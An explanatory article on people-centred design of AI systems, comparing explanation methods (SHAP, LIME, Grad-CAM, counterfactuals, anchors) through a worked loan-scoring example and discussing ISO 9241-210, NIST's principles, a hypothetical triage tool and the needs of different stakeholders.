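# People-centred design of AI systems and the choice of explanation method

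## What kinds of explanation can an AI system give?

People-centred design, also known as human-centred design, is the practice of designing a system around the needs, tasks and circumstances of the people who use it or are affected by it. In artificial intelligence (AI), one of the many choices it affects is how a system should explain its outputs. When a bank's AI system scores a loan application, the engineer who maintains the system, the clerk who acts on the score and the applicant who never sees the software may all want an explanation of the score. They differ in what they already know and in what they want to do with the explanation.

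Explainable AI (XAI) is the field concerned with making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the term back half a century to expert systems and describe the present work on machine learning as a second wave. They hold that the quality of an explanation depends on what its recipient already knows and wants to achieve, so it cannot be judged from the model alone. An explanation's audience is the people it is meant for. A decision subject is a person the system helps to make a decision about, such as a loan applicant. XAI methods produce very different kinds of explanation, so choosing one for an audience requires knowing what each produces.

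### A model small enough to read

A model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. The inputs, which researchers also call features, are facts about a case, such as a person's income. The output is a number or a category. In machine learning a computer fits the procedure to past data, where a programmer would once have written it by hand. An invented loan model can carry all the examples below:

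score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves any application that scores 40 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 5 and one missed payment. The score is 60 − 15 − 10 = 35, so the lender refuses the loan.

An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow directly. Examples include short decision trees and brief lists of if-then rules. The model's size matters as much as its form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can take in a prediction to which hundreds of inputs contribute, even if every weight is shown.

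A deep neural network may perform millions of multiplications to produce a single output. To explain such a model, developers apply a separate method after it has given its output, which produces a post-hoc explanation. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. Post-hoc explanations are usually approximations, so they may not be faithful.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model can never be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An approximation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin therefore recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and denies that they must be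 less accurate. In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. A three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool in US courts that uses more than 130 factors.

That evidence comes from data in tables with meaningful columns, the kind a lender has. It is less relevant to photographs, where Rudin acknowledges that deep networks brought major gains. Liao and Varshney add that developers often choose opaque models because they take less human effort or come ready-made. They also argue that an approximation can be good enough for some purposes. For example, someone who just wants to anticipate what a system will do next may only need a rough rule.

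Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's 35, while a global or model-level explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. The loan formula provides both at once, which a large network cannot do.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The number means nothing without a point of comparison. Take as the reference an average applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 4 and no missed payment, who scores 58. The refused applicant scores 23 points less, and the attribution divides those 23 points:

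- income: 2 × (30 − 35) = −10
- debt: −3 × (5 − 4) = −3
- missed payments: −10 × (1 − 0) = −10

This attribution shows what pulled the score below the average, and by how much. The numbers change with the reference. If the reference is a person with an income of 30, a debt of 2 and no missed payment, who scores 54, income contributes 0, debt −9 and the missed payment −10. Both attributions are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field, concludes that every attribution method rests on choices of this kind, and asks researchers to report them along with the numbers.

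The division is easy here because the loan model only adds things up. Where inputs interact, one needs a principle for sharing out the credit, and the usual one is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine the inputs joining a team one at a time. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output when that input joins, over every possible order of joining. For input j among n inputs:

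φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through all groups of inputs that leave out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The value function v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the group S arrives before j. Three inputs make eight groups:

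| Values taken from the applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58 | approve |
| income | 48 | approve |
| debt | 55 | approve |
| missed payment | 48 | approve |
| income and debt | 45 | approve |
| income and missed payment | 38 | refuse |
| debt and missed payment | 45 | approve |
| all three | 35 | refuse |

Adding income lowers the score by 10 in every case: from 58 to 48, from 55 to 45, from 48 to 38 and from 45 to 35. The Shapley value of income is the average of these changes, −10. The same reasoning gives −3 for debt and −10 for the missed payment. For any linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves.

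Independence matters because another common version of v(S) estimates the unknown inputs from the known ones. Suppose that people with an income of 30 typically have a debt of 3. If only the income is known, the expected score is then 60 − 9 = 51, so income lowers the score by 7 points when it is added first, and the actual debt of 5 lowers it by another 6. The formula for the score is the same, but this version attributes less of the drop to income and more to debt.

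*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that explaining a yes-or-no decision takes a different value function from explaining the score behind it. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the Shapley formula assigns half of the refusal to income, half to the missed payment and nothing to debt (right-hand column of the table). Yet paying the debt down to 3.33 would get the loan approved. Both are true because the attribution only compares the applicant's debt with a debt of 4, at which the application would still fail with 38 points. An applicant who took "debt: 0" to mean "my debt does not matter" would be misled. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against this kind of reading, because a Shapley value cannot tell an applicant how much the score would rise if they earned €300 more.

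### SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM

Suppose the lender adds a clause to the model that subtracts 6 more points if a person has both an income below 32 and a missed payment. The applicant now scores 29, and the order in which features join matters. Income lowers the score by 10 points if it joins before the missed payment and by 16 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orderings, so income's Shapley value is −13. The missed payment also gets −13 and debt stays at −3, so the values add up to −29, the full difference between 58 and the applicant's score.

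*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which extends this averaging to models of any kind. The number of groups doubles with each new input and passes a billion at thirty inputs, so in practice SHAP usually estimates the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, one variant, runs the model on a sample of groups and fits a linear regression to the results, weighted so that the estimates converge on the Shapley values. To simulate a missing input, it commonly substitutes values from other cases in the data, which can produce descriptions of people who could not exist when inputs are correlated.

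Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties together: the contributions add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input whose effect on the output grows never loses credit. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an ad hoc way of dividing credit among inputs. However, the theorem determines the contributions only after someone has chosen v(S), the value assigned to each subset S of the inputs, and much of the disagreement comes from that choice.

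LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a short linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation. A version that slightly changes numerical inputs would recover the original loan formula's coefficients of 2, −3 and −10. With the extra clause in force, the result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. LIME finds a coefficient of −16 for a missed payment if the copies' incomes stay between 29 and 31, but one between −10 and −16 if many incomes exceed 32.

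Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A developer can act on such a finding, but LIME is less reliable for someone who needs a dependable account of a single case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's explanations are themselves uncertain because it samples at random.

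Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated common explanation methods from 1 to 5 in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. LIME got 2 and SHAP got 5 for naming only inputs that influence the output. The 5 is for exact Shapley values, and the ratings are the researchers' judgement of the literature, not measurements. Explanations from different methods also conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ranking of inputs).

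The usual attribution for an image is a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that counted most. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces one from a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images. The network's last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks the paper used, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. For a given class, say "dog", Grad-CAM computes the gradient, which is how much the dog score would change with a small change in each cell. It averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. It then stretches the result over the photograph to show which regions raised the dog score.

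A saliency map shows where in an image the evidence is, but not how the network used that region. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a single photograph. According to Sarpong and Commey, Grad-CAM's averaging can also produce maps that do not reflect the network's output. HiResCAM, a later variant, omits the averaging for that reason.

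### Counterfactuals, examples and rules

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. The refused applicant needed 5 more points. An income of 32.5 or a debt of 3.33 would have provided them. With no missed payment, the score would have been 45. Smaller changes can also be combined, so an income of 31 with a debt of 4 would have given exactly 40.

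Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for decision subjects, with European data-protection law in mind. Their ideal counterfactual describes the "closest possible world", the one with the smallest change, but they leave the measure of closeness open. In the loan case, cutting the debt by 1,667 euros is a smaller change in euros than raising income by 2,500, but a larger one in percentages, at 33 per cent against 8. A counterfactual may also involve something the applicant cannot change, such as a payment missed last year. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single nearest one. None of these counterfactuals gives the applicant the reason the score was 35, or the weight of each input in it.

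Example-based explanations show similar past cases. The lender might show the applicant one person with an income of 31, a debt of 5 and one missed payment, who scored 37 and got no loan, and another with an income of 33 and the same debt and payment record, who scored 41 and got one. The applicant can then see how the system treated similar people without doing any arithmetic, but has to work out which difference decided the outcome. This is hard when the cases differ in several ways. The examples may also have played no part in producing the output. Some models classify a new case by finding its nearest neighbours, and the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* notes that the neighbours then fully explain the prediction. The loan formula doesn't use past cases, so its examples only illustrate what it does.

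A rule gives conditions under which the output stays the same. In the loan model, for example, every applicant with an income of 30 or less, a debt of 4 or more and at least one missed payment is refused, because none of them can score above 38. Researchers call such a rule an anchor. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes anchors by their coverage, which is the share of cases that meet the conditions, and their precision, which is the share of those cases with the same output. Dropping the debt condition would raise the coverage and lower the precision, because the rule would then include some people with small debts who are approved. People can use a rule to tell when they can count on a result, but not to predict the output for someone outside its conditions. An applicant with an income of 31 might be approved or refused.

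### Confidence, and the model as a whole

The loan formula produces a score, not a probability, so a score of 35 does not show how often refusing such an applicant is a mistake. Suppose the lender once granted loans to 100 people with scores near 35, and 20 of them failed to repay. The system could then express its confidence by stating that about one in five applicants like this one defaults. A clerk with the power to overrule the system may need that figure more than any attribution, even though the figure gives no reason for the score. Liao and Varshney count information about uncertainty, performance and training data as explanation in a broad sense, because users ask for it.

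A model-level summary of the original loan model fits in one sentence: every thousand euros of income adds 2 points, every thousand of debt subtracts 3, every missed payment subtracts 10, and 40 points are enough for approval. For an opaque model, developers have to build the summary. They may train a small decision tree to imitate the model, or shuffle the values of one input at a time and measure how much the error grows. They may also draw a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average output changes as one input varies.

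Averages can hide differences between applicants, though. In the loan model with the extra clause, if a quarter of all applicants earn less than 32, a first missed payment lowers the score by an average of 10 + 6 × ¼ = 11.5 points. The quarter who earn less than 32 lose 16 points and the rest lose 10, so no applicant actually loses 11.5. This kind of summary describes how the system generally works, which can help an auditor or a new user. An applicant who wants to know about one refusal needs a local explanation.

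### Plain language, faithful and plausible

Most people outside the field would expect an explanation in words. The refused applicant could be told, "Your income is below the average for our applicants, and you have missed a payment. Your debt counted for less." A few lines of code can produce these sentences from the attribution, and they are then as faithful as the attribution, though they omit the numbers. The applicant learns in general terms why the score was low, but not how far it fell short or what would change the result.

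The same lender could send a letter that attributes the refusal to a recent change of address. The letter would be plausible, meaning that it would convince many applicants, but unfaithful, because the loan model has no input for addresses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers too often fail to distinguish the two qualities. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. This training rewards sentences that resemble human reasons but does not guarantee that they match what the model did. Liao and Varshney call such texts a complete approximation but see some value in them for lay people who want a sense of whether a prediction is valid.

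An explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still be unfaithful. Rudin writes that most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race, though both inputs correlate with race in the data. A second model that imitates one of these using race could therefore reproduce many of its predictions and produce the explanation that a person is high-risk because they are black. That would misdescribe the original model's calculation and confuse a judge or defendant about what to dispute.

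Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is unfaithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as erasing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. If an explanation ranks the applicant's address highest but the score stays at 35 when the address is erased, the explanation fails the test. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some such test, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of case than label it faithful or unfaithful. This has proved difficult because the tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes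 faithfulness as an open validation problem.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may convey little. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the output alone does. They prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP values and anchors are uninformative when it could be a decision tree of any size. All four become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple in a suitable sense, for instance that the tree is shallow. An applicant who learns that an income of 32.5 would have been enough cannot conclude that 33 would be enough too, unless they also know that the score never falls as income rises.

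## What does people-centred design require in practice?

What an explanation conveys depends on what its recipient already knows, so a design team has to learn about that person before it picks a method. The usual reference for how to do this is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210:2019), from the International Organization for Standardization. The standard covers interactive systems of every kind, from vending machines to process control. This second edition makes only minor changes to the first, from 2010. AI explainability has its own specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254.

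### Six principles and four activities

ISO asks design teams to follow six principles:

- Base the design on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments.
- Involve users throughout design and development.
- Let evaluation from the users' point of view drive and refine the design.
- Repeat the steps until the result is good enough.
- Design for the whole user experience, which includes people's expectations and feelings as well as ease of use.
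- Bring several disciplines and perspectives into the team.

The work consists of four activities. The team describes the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their physical, social and organisational surroundings. It then derives requirements from this description, produces designs that might meet them, and evaluates those designs against the requirements. A finding at any point can send the team back to an earlier activity.

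According to ISO, repeating the design cycle is useful because people can express their needs better when they have a possible solution in front of them. For example, a bank clerk who has never seen a feature attribution would struggle to say in an interview whether one would help.

ISO also lists an incomplete understanding of user needs as one of the major sources of system failure, and says that teams that follow the approach will have lower training and support costs. It gives no figures for these benefits, so the only support for them is professional experience.

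### People who are affected but are not users

ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because the standard also deals with effects on people whom designers would not normally count as users. In its definitions, a user is someone who interacts with the system, including people who operate it, work with its output or maintain it. A stakeholder is any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. The clerk who acts on a loan score is therefore a user, while the applicant whom the lender refuses is a stakeholder and often not a user. (An applicant who types their details into an online form is arguably both.)

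If the lender's team thinks only of users, it will design an explanation for the clerk and perhaps reuse it in the refusal letter. The clerk may most need an error rate, but that is of little use to an applicant who wants to know what would have secured the loan.

ISO tells teams to identify everyone the system may affect, directly or indirectly, but the standard's principles on involvement and evaluation mention only users. A team could therefore list refused applicants as stakeholders, never speak to any of them, and still claim to have followed all six principles.

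### What researchers added for AI

Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, reviewed 109 publications on the subject and found that about two in three did not define it. Where there was a definition, it most often came from Ben Shneiderman, a researcher in human-computer interaction. For Shneiderman, the aim is to augment people, which means improving what they can do instead of replacing them. Shneiderman also rejected the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and put the two on separate scales. The lender could build any of four systems:

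| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| Little automation | The clerk works out the score by hand and has to follow it | The clerk decides each case on their own judgement |
| Much automation | The software scores applicants and sends out refusals | The software scores applicants; the clerk sees the borderline cases and can reverse any decision |

Shneiderman recommends the kind of system in the bottom right-hand corner. The scales are separate in principle, but in an office both depend on the clerk's time. Carefully checking all of the day's 300 scores would save the clerk little work, but the clerk has only nominal control without checking some of them. Explanations can help the clerk pick out the few scores that are worth checking.

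Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, expects AI systems to develop from tools into collaborators, with people keeping final authority over decisions. Xu concedes that some researchers, including Shneiderman, worry that the idea of human-AI teams could lead designers to give up human control.

Augmentation and control mostly concern the person using the system. A lender could augment its clerks and leave them in full control without doing anything for applicants. The European sense of "human-centric" is broader. Schmager and colleagues cite the European Commission's expert group on AI, which in 2019 asked for AI that serves humanity and the common good, and based this on the special moral status of human beings. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, quotes a related European definition built on fundamental rights and human dignity. A refused applicant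 has those rights even if they never use the software. *The European commitment to human-centered technology* similarly interprets the EU's AI Act as a democratic call for systems that people can understand and control.

*Understanding Human-Centred AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2025) describes the field by its purposes, values and properties. The purposes include augmentation, automation and AI autonomy. The values relate to ethics, safety and performance, and the properties are oversight, comprehension and integrity. Explanations mainly support comprehension, which in turn supports oversight.

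This description is very broad. Some older definitions contrast human-centred AI with automation, but this one includes automation among the purposes of human-centred AI. Almost any product would fit somewhere on the list, so we can't use it to tell whether a team has done people-centred work. The researchers' 2023 definition is more useful for that, because it requires teams to apply human-centred design practices and to consider whether the AI system is necessary.

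### Four principles for the explanation itself

For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed what an explainable system should achieve. They accept that some AI systems need no explanations. The others should meet four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
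- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation is faithful.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough. Given a photograph of an apple, a classifier of bird species should report that it found no bird.

An explanation's accuracy is separate from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation can correctly describe how a system reached a wrong answer, which may help someone notice the mistake.

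Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a tension between their "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" principles. A detailed account of a model may be accurate but useless to most people, and shortening it to make it clear may leave out much of what the model did. Their example is a tornado warning, which tells people to take action but not why forecasters issued it. By some measures it is a poor explanation, but its brevity helps a wide audience act fast.

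Omissions do more harm in the loan case. An applicant who reads "Your debt counted for less" may see no point in paying off debt, although doing so could get the loan approved. Both messages are incomplete, but only the one about debt omits something that affects what the reader does next. A team therefore has to know what the recipient is about to decide, because aiming for a medium length does not resolve the tension between brevity and completeness.

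Phillips and colleagues suggest that a system may count as more explainable if it can generate more than one type of explanation. The lender could state the shortfall and two ways to close it in the letter, and keep the full calculation for an auditor. This eases the tension as long as the short version does not lead anyone to a conclusion that the full version contradicts.

### A triage tool, from start to finish

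Published design principles for explainable AI deal with the explanation itself much more often than with the process of designing it. *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collects 330 principles from 35 papers published before November 2023. Of these, 137 concerned the explanation itself, such as what it should contain. Only 11 were about involving users and other stakeholders, 3 about understanding the task and 2 about iteration. These counts reflect what researchers write, which may differ from what developers do. Categorising the principles also took some judgement, and an independent coder's agreement with the first author was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hughes and colleagues conclude that human-centred explainable AI is a design process and not another type of technique.

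In a hypothetical hospital's emergency department, a triage nurse gives each arriving patient an urgency level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). The hospital wants a tool that suggests a level from the patient's age, symptoms, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level. One team trains the most accurate model it can and, a month before launch, adds a bar chart of SHAP values beside each suggestion. Another team follows the ISO cycle.

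The second team begins in the department, before choosing a model. It finds that nurses have about three minutes per patient, with frequent interruptions, and that patients can see the screen. The nurses rarely hesitate over levels 1 and 5, but they do hesitate between 2 and 3, over people who look well but might get worse. One of the clinical principles that Hughes and colleagues collected is to find where complex decisions arise in the workflow, and not to supply data that doctors already know. The team also lists the people who will never use the tool, including patients, their relatives and the doctors who take over, whereas the team with the bar chart has only pictured "a clinician".

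Next come the requirements. For the late team there is just one, that the system must provide an explanation, and the chart meets it as soon as it appears on the screen. The other team writes requirements that a design could fail:

- When the tool and the nurse disagree, the nurse can find the measurement behind the suggestion within ten seconds.
- The tool suggests no level for children, because all the training data came from adults.
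- A patient can find out in plain words why someone else went first, and whom to tell if they feel worse.

Some needs conflict. Nurses want to see the estimated risk, but a patient who reads it over the nurse's shoulder may be frightened, so the team moves it to a handheld device. The team also shows no explanation when the nurse and the tool agree on level 1, since nobody has time to read one.

The designs start as paper sketches. For one patient, the team draws a bar chart, a set of similar past cases and the single line "Level 2 suggested: breathing rate 26, measured at 14:05." Suppose most nurses choose the line and want the rest available on request. That fits a remark by Hughes and colleagues that in time-critical work a timely explanation may matter more than a traceable one. Because the team has not yet settled on a model, it can also compare a neural network with a short points score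 that nurses could add up themselves, and drop any input that nurses cannot check. The late team already has a finished model, so it can only choose among post-hoc methods.

The late team evaluates the chart by asking the nurses whether they like it. The other team has nurses work through recorded cases, including some in which the tool is wrong. In one, a sensor has slipped off a patient's finger, and the tool suggests level 2 because of an oxygen reading of 81 per cent. The suggestion is wrong, but the explanation accurately gives the reading behind it, so a nurse who sees the reading can check the sensor. The tests might also show that some nurses stop examining the patient once a level appears on the device. The team would then have to correct its description of how nurses work and change when the suggestion appears. After launch, it records the cases in which nurses overrule the tool.

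This takes weeks of nurses' time, and if only day-shift volunteers take part, the team may still design for a calmer department than the one the night shift works in. ISO therefore asks that participants reflect the range of people who will use the system.

### The critics

Guest argues that calling some AI "human-centred" adds nothing, because all AI involves human cognition. Guest defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which a machine appears to take over some human cognitive labour, however small. An abacus can qualify, and so can an alarm clock, which replaced the people who used to wake dockworkers. Guest focuses instead on what the relationship does to people. It can enhance their abilities, replace some of their labour without harm, or displace it, which makes them lose skills and hides the work of others. A calculator does not harm an adult who can already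 add, for example, but it may prevent a child from learning how.

Programmers and the low-paid workers who refine chatbots' outputs do some of the hidden work. A feature attribution for the triage tool would list pulse and breathing rate, but not the nurses whose past decisions supplied the training data. Guest adds that a system does not automatically uphold values such as explainability, because people have to keep upholding them.

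Guest's questions about skill and labour are useful to a design team. The triage tool might enhance an experienced nurse's skill but displace the learning of a trainee who has never sorted patients without it. Guest's verdict on current products is harder to accept. Guest classes image generators, companion chatbots and essay-writing with language models as harmful displacement in every case, but the calculator example shows that a device's effect can depend on who uses it and when.

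Another critique draws on *The Order of Things*, in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault treats "the human" as a recent idea that may one day disappear. It argues that hardly anyone calls their own work machine-centred, so advocates of human-centred AI must show that the values behind other AI are less human. They would need a fixed definition of the human to do this, and people have used such definitions to exclude and oppress others. If the ideal becomes a person whose abilities AI has extended, those who cannot or will not use AI may count for less. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* finds that prominent texts in the field treat people in universal and individual terms, and calls for more attention to political life. *A plea for inhuman-centred AI* (2024) argues for a broader view of the human that includes vulnerability.

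The best reply is to give up the grand claim and keep the procedure. A team that follows ISO needs to know about the particular nurses, patients and waiting room it is designing for, rather than have a theory of human nature, and it expects these people to differ from one another. It can criticise other developers for guessing what their audience needed when they could have found out, without accusing them of caring about machines more than people. The procedure can also include Guest's hidden workers, since people who label data have an interest in the system and so meet ISO's definition of a stakeholder.

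The reply doesn't address who has the power to decide whether and how a tool is used. Nurses who take part in every test can improve the display, but they may have no say if the hospital then uses the tool to justify employing fewer of them. Patients may have no say in whether the hospital buys it. ISO's principles require a team to listen to users, but not to give anyone a vote.

### Telling the practice from the slogan

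Since any developer can adopt the label, an outsider has to look for traces of the work. A hospital that is considering a triage tool could ask the supplier for the following:

- A description of the context of use that is older than the choice of model. If it is newer, the team probably fitted the audience to the product.
- The names of the groups that the tool affects but that never use it, with a record of what their members said.
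- At least one requirement that the explanation could have failed. "Displays SHAP values" does not qualify.
- Results from cases in which the tool was wrong. Satisfaction scores are no substitute, because people can like an explanation that does not help them.
- An instance in which the team considered giving no explanation, or not using AI, and its reasons for the choice.
- An account of whose work the tool changes, including who loses practice at a skill and who labels the data.
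- The name of someone who reviews problems after launch and has the authority to withdraw the tool.
- A design decision that the team reversed after watching people use a prototype.

A supplier could write several of these documents after the fact. The reversed decision is harder to invent, because the hospital can ask to see the earlier version.

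## Who needs an explanation, and what do they want from it?

A description of the context of use starts with a list of people, and the quickest way to draw up that list is by role. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, and Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, summarise several schemes that give each role its own needs. Applied to the lender, they look roughly like this:

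| Role | At the lender | What the schemes expect them to want |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The engineer who maintains the model | To find out whether it works as intended, and to fix it |
| Person who decides with the system's help | The clerk | To know when to trust a score, and to decide better |
| Decision subject | The applicant | To find out whether the lender treated them fairly |
| Manager | The head of lending | Enough confidence in the model to put it to use |
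| Auditor | An outside examiner | To retrace a decision, especially after something has gone wrong |
| Regulator | The financial supervisor | To establish that decisions are fair and safe |

IBM has built a demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. But Hoffman and colleagues point out that much of what researchers have written about each role's needs is speculation, and that few of them had asked people in those roles.

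Developers were the first to benefit from explanations. According to Suresh and colleagues, interviews reported by Bhatt and colleagues in 2020 found that many organisations using machine learning said they wanted to give users insight into their systems, but that only developers used the explanation methods. IBM may have been somewhat ahead. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) looked at a sample of its AI products and found that about two thirds gave some description of the data or algorithm, and 37.5 per cent explained individual decisions.

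More recent counts cover research rather than products. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a 2024 review of 512 articles on explainable AI, almost 60 per cent of which contained no evaluation. Only 8 per cent included a qualitative evaluation with domain experts. These figures don't show who uses explanations at work today, but they suggest that developers who pick a published method usually have little evidence of what other people can do with it.

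### Knowledge and goals instead of roles

Suresh and colleagues object that a person's role is a poor guide to what they need. A doctor and a patient both act on a medical model's output, the doctor by prescribing a treatment and the patient by agreeing to it. Some schemes therefore put them in the same group, although they differ greatly in medical knowledge. An auditor may want as much detail about individual inputs as a developer but lack a developer's training. Needs also change as people get used to a system, even if their role stays the same.

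Sorting people into novices and experts has its own problem, because it puts everyone on a single scale. Suresh and colleagues instead describe what a person knows separately from what that person wants. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge:

- Formal knowledge is theory that people learn by studying.
- Instrumental knowledge is the ability to use tools and apply the theory.
- Personal knowledge comes from experience, and includes a person's values.

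Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from (such as lending) or the wider social and physical surroundings, called the milieu. The other side consists of two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, and seven more immediate objectives. A person may want to improve the model, check that it complies with rules, decide what to do with an output, justify a decision to someone else, find out how their data is used, learn about the subject, or contest a decision.

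One of their examples is a refused mortgage applicant who wants to contest the decision. The applicant lives in a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders have systematically denied people credit because of where they live, often along racial lines. By role, this person is a decision subject like every other refused applicant. A team that thinks in roles might send all of them the same counterfactual: "You would have received the loan if your income had been $3,000 higher."

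Described by knowledge and goals, the same person knows little about machine learning but a great deal about how lenders treat the area, and wants to overturn the decision. This makes them more like the auditor than like an applicant who hopes to qualify next year. They need evidence of whether the model discriminates, such as approval rates for people with similar finances in other neighbourhoods. The counterfactual does not provide this evidence, and Suresh and colleagues add that it makes the applicant responsible for changing.

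Suresh and colleagues tested their framework by using it to classify the people and needs in 58 papers on interpretability. Improving a model and justifying a decision each came up in 21 papers, contesting a decision in 7, and finding out how one's data is used in 6. The papers on the last two needs mostly gave legal arguments for them rather than developing methods to meet them. One purpose, persuading the user, did not fit the framework because it is a goal of the company rather than of the person who receives the explanation.

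Suresh and colleagues' framework can describe 58 papers, but it may not help anyone design a better explanation, and they call some of its expected benefits speculative. It is also laborious, because nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 combinations, whereas a team can find most roles on an organisation chart. The two approaches work best in sequence. A team can first use roles to notice whom it has left out, then ask about knowledge and goals to learn how people within a role differ.

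Interviews support the objection to grouping people by role. Hoffman and colleagues spoke to 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and used the results to write the Stakeholder Playbook, a guide for developers. It lists what people in various roles want explained, whom they need to be able to consult, and what an explainer should be careful about. Sixteen of the 18 had experience in more than one role. People in different roles can also share needs. For instance, end-users and policy analysts may both need to know about edge cases, where a system approaches the limits of its data.

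The interviewees talked less about receiving explanations than about working things out for themselves. One described changing the inputs one at a time and checking the tool's answer against a separate analysis before having to present the result to a commander. Others went to the engineers, and one had learned more from YouTube than from any official explanation. They asked about the training data more often than about the algorithm, and five complained that the explanations were always too superficial or too detailed. All the interviewees had postgraduate degrees, and many could reach a developer. An applicant refused a loan usually can't, so they depend much more on what the lender chooses to write.

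### A bank of questions

Liao and colleagues took a different approach and represented each need as a question that someone might ask. They began with the explanation methods that existed, worked out which questions each could answer, and added questions about a system's data, output and performance. This gave nine categories, shown here with invented questions from the lender's clerk:

| Category | A question the clerk might ask |
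|---|---|
| Input | Which past loans did the model learn from? |
| Output | What should I do with a score of 35? |
| Performance | How often is a refusal a mistake? |
| How | What does the model consider in general? |
| Why | Why did this applicant score 35? |
| Why not | Why didn't this applicant reach 40? |
| What if | What would the score be without the missed payment? |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would get this loan approved? |
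| How to still be this | How far could an approved applicant's income fall before we refused? |

They then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM who knew the users of its AI products. Each listed the questions that users asked before going through cards with the prepared ones, which allowed questions to emerge that no existing method could answer. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Another 22 had little to do with AI in general, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 led to new entries in the bank, including questions about how the system would change over time, what a term meant, and what had happened to other people who used the system.

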